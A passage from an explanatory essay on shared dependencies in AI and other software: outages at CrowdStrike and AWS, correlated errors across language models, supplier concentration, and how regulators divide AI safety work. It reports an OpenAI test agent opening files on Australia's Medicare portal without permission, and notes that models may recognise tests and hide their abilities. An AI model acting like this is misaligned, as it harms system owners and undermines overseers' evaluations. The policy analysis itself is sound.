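The check in step 4 relied on the same mistaken number as the file it was checking, so β was 1 for this error. CrowdStrike also puts each version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification tests with the files current at the time. The company classes these files as configuration data, not code. The July file came after the tests, so the certificate provided no evidence about the combination of software and file that crashed.

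Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and healthcare among the services affected. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and some banks had trouble with payments. Researchers in San Diego later found signs of lost network services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could observe, although CrowdStrike disputed their method. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level.

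An airline's engineers could have foreseen that a check-in computer might crash and bought a backup, but the backup would have crashed too if both computers ran Falcon.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, had a different kind of failure on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began in DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the failure to the software that maintains DynamoDB's network addresses.

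For reliability, AWS ran three copies of the program that updates these addresses, each in a separate group of data centres. One copy checked that its list was newer than the list in use, then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, a second copy installed a much newer list. The slow copy then overwrote that list with its own, older one, which the second copy deleted as out of date, leaving the service with no addresses. None of the copies could repair the record, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

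The three copies protected AWS against the loss of a building, but two of them together caused the outage. The database was unreachable for less than three hours, yet customers had problems for over fourteen. The system that starts new servers depended on the database, and the backlog overwhelmed that system when the database returned. AWS had no established procedure for that situation. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

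During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their data in other AWS regions could still use them, though the copies fell behind the originals. Copies on other continents would not have helped a CrowdStrike customer whose machines all had the same faulty file.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

A supplier of AI models can have an outage like AWS's or send out a bad update like CrowdStrike's. A model can also stay online and give everyone the same wrong answer. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, from the Bank for International Settlements, treats dependence on a few suppliers and the widespread use of similar models and data as separate vulnerabilities in finance. The second could make markets move together.

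Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a more accurate algorithm that the other firms can also use. The firm that chooses first takes the candidate at the top of its list. If the next firm uses the same list, it gets the runner-up and repeats any mistakes in the ranking, whereas if it makes its own list, it may spot a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated. Each firm can therefore gain by adopting the algorithm, yet the firms can together end up with worse employees than if none had adopted it.

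Suppose, for illustration, that five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good applicants, independently of one another. Only 1 good applicant in 100,000 would be refused by all five. If the lenders all switch to the same model, and it wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good applicants, they make half as many mistakes, but 1 good applicant in 20 can't get a loan from any of them.

### Measurements of correlated errors

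In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether organisations could avoid this problem by choosing different models. They used the published answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

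| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even when their companies and designs differed. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it scored weaker models too highly, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would also have given them.

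In another experiment, 20 models rated 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and simulated firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job, 75 per cent would have got none. Some of these rejections are appropriate, since an unsuitable applicant should be turned down everywhere.

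Later studies point the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth is:

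n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasters with a correlation ρ of 0.68 are equivalent to only 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 70.2 per cent for a single agent.

### What the tests leave out

Some of this agreement comes from how researchers measure it. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. On multiple-choice tests, models can also agree because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will count as sharing an error. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of monoculture can "virtually disappear" when analysts choose a different baseline for independence or a different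 set of models and questions.

None of these figures is a β for a product in use. A hospital that wants one model to check another's summaries needs to know how often both miss the same allergy. The 60 per cent figure doesn't measure this, because it counts only cases in which both models failed. Deployed models also work with instructions, databases, filters and human reviewers that the tests leave out. Because of these, the same model may fail on different patients at two hospitals, and different models may make the same errors if they depend on the same out-of-date drug database.

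Given the test results, the hospital cannot safely assume that a second supplier provides an independent check. It would have to measure how much the two suppliers' errors overlap on its own files.

### Reliance on a few suppliers

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has studied the supply side more closely than most bodies. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on British surveys of financial firms.

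| British financial firms | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses that an outside supplier implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Top three model suppliers' share of all those named | 18% | 44% |

The top three cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of the times that firms named a cloud supplier in the survey. This share does not measure how much work each supplier does. Firms also rated only 12 per cent of their uses of large pre-trained models as highly material. But the FSB describes a supply chain with five layers, from chips and cloud services through data and models to finished applications. Two banks that use rival models may therefore depend on the same cloud company without knowing it.

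Supervisors know little about how easily a bank could switch suppliers. Many of the authorities that answered the FSB's survey asked firms about outside suppliers, but there was little sign that any had studied the alternatives in depth. The FSB does mention one piece of evidence from actual use, a working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders were evidently using ChatGPT, but this is far from showing that an outage could endanger a market.

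The FSB followed this with draft guidance in June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft covers business continuity and concentration among suppliers, but the law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend it as an international standard or design it for the risks of the most capable models. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors asking for "resilience amongst critical third-party providers". The FSB published the final guidance on 15 October, and its main changes concerned human oversight of AI agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

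### One good component or many weak ones

There are good reasons to share a supplier. A large supplier can afford tests and specialists that a small clinic cannot, and the FSB itself says that outside suppliers can improve a firm's resilience. It also warns that using too many suppliers makes a firm's systems harder to manage.

Suppose that 100 hospitals each run their own records system, which fails 1 day in 100. Over 1,000 days they lose 1,000 hospital-days of access to records, usually at one or two hospitals at a time. If they all move to a shared system that fails 1 day in 1,000, they lose only 100 hospital-days, but all on the same day. The shared system is clearly the better choice for appointment letters. It may not be for emergency care, because a hospital without records can send ambulances to its neighbours only if they still have theirs.

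Most of the academic argument is about hiring, where the case against monoculture has weakened. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan examine three objections to monoculture and doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the harm in one type of hiring market and finds no grave risk there. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms hired best when they all used the latest models, although their mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models. Applicants who found work also got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

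These results do not transfer easily to hospitals or power grids. The models measure who gets which job in a hiring market, where vacancies are filled regardless. They do not cover a case in which every emergency department fails on the same day.

### Remedies and their limits

Using several suppliers reduces β only to the extent that the suppliers differ. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for investment management with 21 AI agents, warns that building the agents on one model could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". It recommends combining models from different developers with conventional programs that do not use a language model. The conventional programs are probably the stronger protection, because the models' errors are so similar. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can disagree about individual people, but that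 training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it. Adding a second supplier also requires testing its model, and retesting whenever the supplier changes it.

Staged updates limit how many customers a bad release can reach. CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group and waits before releasing it more widely. Customers can also choose when to receive it. If the company had sent the July file to 1 per cent of the affected machines first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. However, delaying a security update often gives attackers more time. Staging also works only if failures appear quickly and are obvious, as crashes are. A model that has started to leave out more allergies could pass through every stage unnoticed.

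A fallback protects against outages if it is fully separate from the shared component. During the AWS outage, the company's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account system then locked out legitimate users. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage revived arguments about using several regions or leaving the public cloud. In a hospital, the fallback for an AI summary is a doctor who reads the file. This takes time and practice, and it helps only if somebody knows that the model has failed.

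Reports from many users may be the only way to detect a quiet failure. Suppose 400 clinics each produce 500 summaries a month, and an update raises the share of summaries that omit an allergy from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A single clinic would go from one omission every 20 months to one every two months, and might well notice nothing unusual. Monthly reports across all the clinics would rise from 20 to 200 if staff noticed and reported every case.

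The same update might also drop important lines from loan files. The FSB has a common format for reporting operational incidents, which financial authorities could use for AI failures. The FSB also encourages them to share information with authorities outside finance. But a clinic and a lender would normally report to different bodies, and might not know that they were using the same version of the same model.

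## Who does the safety work

An insurance engineer in the 1860s could inspect boilers in almost any trade, because corrosion weakens iron in a brewery much as it does in a mill. General-purpose AI models have no equivalent inspector, because few people understand both the model and the ship, clinic or bank that uses it. Governments and companies therefore split the safety work by sector, by type of hazard or by place in the supply chain, and most countries now do some of each.

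### By sector: the maritime regulator

McDermid and colleagues give the example of shipping companies that use AI to plan voyages and save fuel. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency in Britain and the Coast Guard in the United States would be responsible for the safety of such a tool. These agencies know what can go wrong at sea. A ship's surveyor will ask how much water a loaded ship needs under its keel and whether a tired officer would notice a bad route, questions that someone who tests language models might not ask.

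Suppose a ship's route-planning tool uses a general-purpose model that sometimes confuses feet with metres. The maritime regulator could require ships to check every planned route against an electronic chart, which might be enough. But it would struggle to find out why the model makes the mistake, or whether the next version will make it more often. McDermid and colleagues write that maritime regulators have neither the legal powers nor the capacity to look at risks beyond shipping. A bigger budget could pay for staff, but if the regulator lacks the power to demand a developer's test results, the law would have to change.

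The same confusion of units could cause a wrong dose in a hospital, and the medicines regulator would have to discover it separately. Some dangers have no sector regulator. McDermid and colleagues mention the use of a model to influence an election, and the same failure hitting the booking systems of every form of transport at once. The maritime agency would see the ferries stop, but it has no duty to consider trains and aircraft.

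The York paper does not draw on a survey of regulators, so its account of what these agencies lack is an informed judgement. The FDA and Europe's aviation agency have published AI guidance, and smaller agencies probably lack the most. But even a well-staffed sector regulator examines a model only as part of the products that come before it.

### By type of hazard: specialist teams

Developers and government institutes tend to organise their work on models by hazard, with separate teams for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also groups its priorities by hazard, under headings that include cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and loss of control.

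Specialists can tell what kind of evidence each danger requires. For weapons, Bengio and colleagues want studies that measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. For harm to users' mental health, they want trials in real conditions and a gradual release, as with a new medicine. They consider the science of preventing child abuse images comparatively mature, and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. A specialist team has to learn this only once, and a sector regulator would have little reason to learn it.

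Leaving a penicillin allergy out of a clinical note is a model error that fits none of those headings well. The specialists also don't know which of a model's small mistakes matter on a ship. Some events belong to several teams. If an AI agent breaks into a computer while looking for a statistic, the cyber team could treat it as an intrusion and the loss-of-control team could treat it as disobedience.

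These teams need deep access, including to models before release and sometimes to versions without safeguards. They also need biologists and security experts who can work with secret material. But Relins and Birks cite a 2024 statement by the British government's own institute that tests could not yet confidently show that a system is safe. Bengio and colleagues add that a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do.

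Testing one company's model also keeps a hazard contained only for a short time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are between 3 and 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the ability. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer withdraw it or restore the safeguards that users remove. The specialists then have to look for misuse wherever it occurs and help likely victims prepare, so they still need to work with the sectors.

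### By place in the supply chain

A developer trains the model, an integrator builds it into a product, and a deployer puts the product to use. Each can check what it controls. The developer can test the model, the integrator can add a guard that compares routes with a chart, and the shipping company that deploys the product can train its officers. England's safety cases for health software are divided in a similar way, with one for the supplier and one for the hospital.

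Safety work is weak where one organisation hands an AI system over to another. Coldicutt, in *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, reports on a review of more than 300 sources about AI in critical systems and workplaces. She concludes that organisations buying AI tools frequently lack the information they need to assess risk meaningfully, partly because suppliers keep their systems secret and supply chains cross many borders. She proposes records that pass in both directions along the supply chain, so that developers also learn what happened to their models in use. The review compiles other people's findings and does not measure how often missing information led to an accident.

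AI agents spread safety work over more parties. Bengio and colleagues find that responsibility for agents is divided among developers, deployers, cloud companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and that none of these can make an agent safe alone. This is accurate, but a company that skipped a check it knew how to do should not use shared responsibility as an excuse. Bengio and colleagues also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they ask for stronger incentives and accountability.

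It is also unclear who counts as a deployer, because anyone can put a general-purpose model to a new use by writing a prompt. A ship's officer who asks a chatbot to shorten the route has deployed a model, although the officer and the shipping company may not think of it that way.

The table applies the three divisions to the voyage-planning tool. The entries are illustrative.

| Who looks | What they would probably catch | What they could miss | What they need |
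|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime regulator | A route too shallow for the ship | The same fault in hospital software | People who can read model tests, and a right to see them |
| Developer's or institute's cyber team | Help with an attack on a port's computers | Confusion between feet and metres | The model before release, and security experts |
| Developer, integrator and shipping company | Faults in the part each one controls | A model update that nobody passed on | Contracts that require notices, test results and records of use |

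### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates models and products separately. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

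The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk products and uses. The start date for AI in products that already have sector rules, such as medical devices and lifts, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, it moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission can act against the developer of a model, but the Act's detailed duties will not apply to a medical device that contains the model until August 2028. The device still has to meet the law on medical devices, which gives patients some protection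 but contains little about the underlying model.

The Act also partly addresses the maritime problem. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk AI system and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it, so a small regulator can draw on the legal powers of a larger one. Authorities will probably make little use of this route before the high-risk duties begin. For ships' equipment, cars, trains and aircraft, the Act mostly leaves the requirements for AI to each sector's own legislation, so those regulators will depend on what lawmakers include in it.

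### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI law, and its sector regulators apply their existing powers. The AI Security Institute, a team inside a government department, tests advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It has expertise that the Maritime and Coastguard Agency lacks, but it relies on developers for access to their models.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's AI policy update, published a week earlier, listed no bill on the most advanced models.

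A single regulator could have a legal right to examine any model, which would close the gap in powers. But it would lack specialist knowledge, such as how deep a loaded tanker sits in the water, so it would have to hire people from every sector or keep asking the existing regulators. If it took over their work, the people who approve the rest of a ship would no longer approve its software. The committee's proposal is therefore more convincing for uses that have no regulator than for ships and medicines.

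### The United States

American federal agencies work by sector, with the Food and Drug Administration responsible for medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft. Illinois and California have passed audit laws, but Congress has not enacted a national equivalent. A developer that operates nationwide may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as boiler makers once followed a common code, but it is not required to.

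Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These arrangements are sensible, and banks have had similar ones for years, but a supervisor can act when a bank's controls are poor. The accord has no legal force, so a signatory that dismissed a critical auditor would risk little beyond its reputation.

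### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an AI agent opened files on an Australian government website without permission. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Services Australia's site publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

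Australia's parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the incident in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on record by this date | 54 |
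| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the problem, tell Australia's cyber intelligence agency and take the site offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI's email. The company apparently did not know about the incident for up to 54 days, and found it only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. It then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia confirmed the problem four days after its staff noticed the email, although it had one website to check and OpenAI had several.

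Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also objected that OpenAI had written to a public mailbox. The agency had set up that mailbox for tips about security problems, so OpenAI's choice was understandable. But its message, about an agent that had acted against its developer's intentions, went into the same queue as everyone else's, and staff did not open it for almost 36 hours.

### Who was responsible

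Services Australia, which was responsible for the website, treated the problem as a cyber incident. It confirmed the weakness, shut the site and looked for other damage. Its staff rated the impact as low, and a briefing for the minister said that the breach had no regulatory implications. That was a reasonable assessment of the leaked data, but it poorly reflected what the incident revealed about the agent, which might have opened more sensitive files if it had been researching another subject.

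Nobody in government was responsible for asking about the agent. Australia had opened an AI Safety Institute in its industry department earlier that year. On 19 September an adviser to the minister asked the agency whether it had contacted the institute. The head of information security replied that it had not, because his team had focused on the cyber side. The federal police later said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

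Services Australia was also outside the model's supply chain. It had not bought or used the model, so OpenAI had no contractual duty to warn it. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Rules that take effect when a company puts a model on the market could easily miss a test like this.

A reporting law might not have covered the incident. California requires developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The law defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, and it is doubtful that aggregate statistics on a foreign website would qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they decide for themselves whether to report such incidents and would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة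 مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

Early accounts of the incident were also incomplete. In September the deputy prime minister said that the agent's contact with three other public bodies, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before it turned to the Medicare site. An authority that recorded only the early account would have missed this attempt.

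### Australia's plans

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, but did not publish the review's findings. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when a model goes rogue, and open their models for evaluation. However, the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published text sets no reporting rule or start date.

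The Australian government also plans an AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The regulator could penalise companies that break safety obligations, refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. Ministers expect to introduce the law in 2027 and are considering making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model.

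That plan would make somebody responsible for the agent as well as the website. It would also separate the experts who test from the officials who punish, which may help because a developer is likely to speak more openly to an institute that cannot fine it. But the institute would supply evidence to the body that can, so developers may treat the two as one.

### A central body behind the sector regulators

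McDermid and colleagues propose a middle course between a single regulator and none. National AI regulators would handle uses that belong to no sector and failures that cross sectors. They would also advise sector regulators such as the maritime agency. Those regulators would continue to approve products and would report any wider problems they noticed to the national AI regulator.

The case for this is partly one of numbers. Suppose that testing a model properly takes eight specialists, and that 15 sector regulators each want the ability to do it. (These figures are illustrative.) If each regulator hired its own team, they would need:

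15 × 8 = 120 specialists

If one central team did the testing and each regulator had two people who could interpret the results, the total would be:

8 + 15 × 2 = 38 people

The saving depends on whether the regulators can share results. They can share a finding that a model confuses units, but each has to work out what that confusion would do in its own sector. The two people at the maritime agency may be harder to hire than the eight at the centre, because they have to understand both ships and models.

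Relins and Birks want a stronger national body, at least for policing, that would produce the evidence on general-purpose models and also decide when police forces may responsibly use them. This would relieve each force of a job it cannot do. But deciding on use would require the national body to judge local procedure and staffing, which it is badly placed to do, and a single mistake would affect every force.

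The Medicare case suggests a more modest requirement. Australia already had a central institute with relevant expertise, but the agency that needed it did not contact it for nine days. A written rule that agencies refer any incident involving an AI agent to the institute on the first day would have required almost no resources. It would not have shortened the 83 days before the email. To shorten that period, the government needs to place a duty on developers.

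### Independent auditors

Auditors can inspect sites where a regulator has no staff, and they can visit often. The British boiler insurers did this well, partly because they lost money when a boiler exploded. An AI auditor who charges a fee and bears none of the loss has less reason to inspect carefully. If the developer also chooses the auditor, it may not rehire a strict one.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. They can fairly easily check whether an AI developer followed its own safety framework, ran the tests it promised and reported the results to its board. But there is no agreed test for whether the framework makes the model safe enough. American steamboat inspectors had a similar problem under the act of 1838, which told them to examine boilers without saying what to look for. Audits of AI developers can still catch broken promises, which has some value as long as nobody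 presents a clean audit as proof of safety.

McDermid and colleagues describe a way to make the checking more critical. The developer would give the regulator a safety case, and a separate team, whose task is to find flaws in the safety case, would submit a "risk case" that argues the opposite. No one has tried this approach on a general-purpose model, and existing regulators would have to change how they work. It also requires two sets of experts, and most countries already have trouble finding one.

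In November, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society, which also publishes Information Age, has an interest in the matter because its members might get the jobs. Still, naming an institute to test models and a regulator to enforce the rules does not ensure that either will find skilled staff.

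### A shared incident database

Reports from several sectors can reveal a fault that each sector would dismiss as chance. Suppose that four regulators each receive an average of two reports a month about omissions by a certain model. (The figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that reports arrive independently.) One month, after an update, each receives five. A regulator that looks only at its own reports has little reason to worry, because the chance of five or more in an ordinary month is:

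P(5 or more, when 2 are expected) ≈ 0.053, or about 1 month in 19

If a regulator watched 20 such models, at least one of them would reach five reports by chance in about two months out of three. Together, though, the four have received 20 reports when they would expect 8:

P(20 or more, when 8 are expected) ≈ 0.00025, or about 1 month in 4,000

Anyone who saw the combined figure would investigate. The figure shows only that something changed, and the cause could still be a new reporting form or a news story that prompted people to look for omissions.

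Getting the reports may be harder than counting them. In the Medicare case, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. He had a fair reason, since publicity about a weakness can attract attackers before it is fixed. A database would therefore need a confidential part that regulators can read immediately and a public part released later. Someone would have to update both when the first account turns out to be wrong.

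The scope of the database also matters. Bengio and colleagues call for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. That would include an attack on a port's computers and perhaps the Medicare case, though officials rated its impact as low. It would exclude the mix-up of feet and metres on the ship and the missing allergy at the clinic. A broader database would include both, but every report would have to name the model and its version, and a shipping company that bought its tool from an integrator may know neither.
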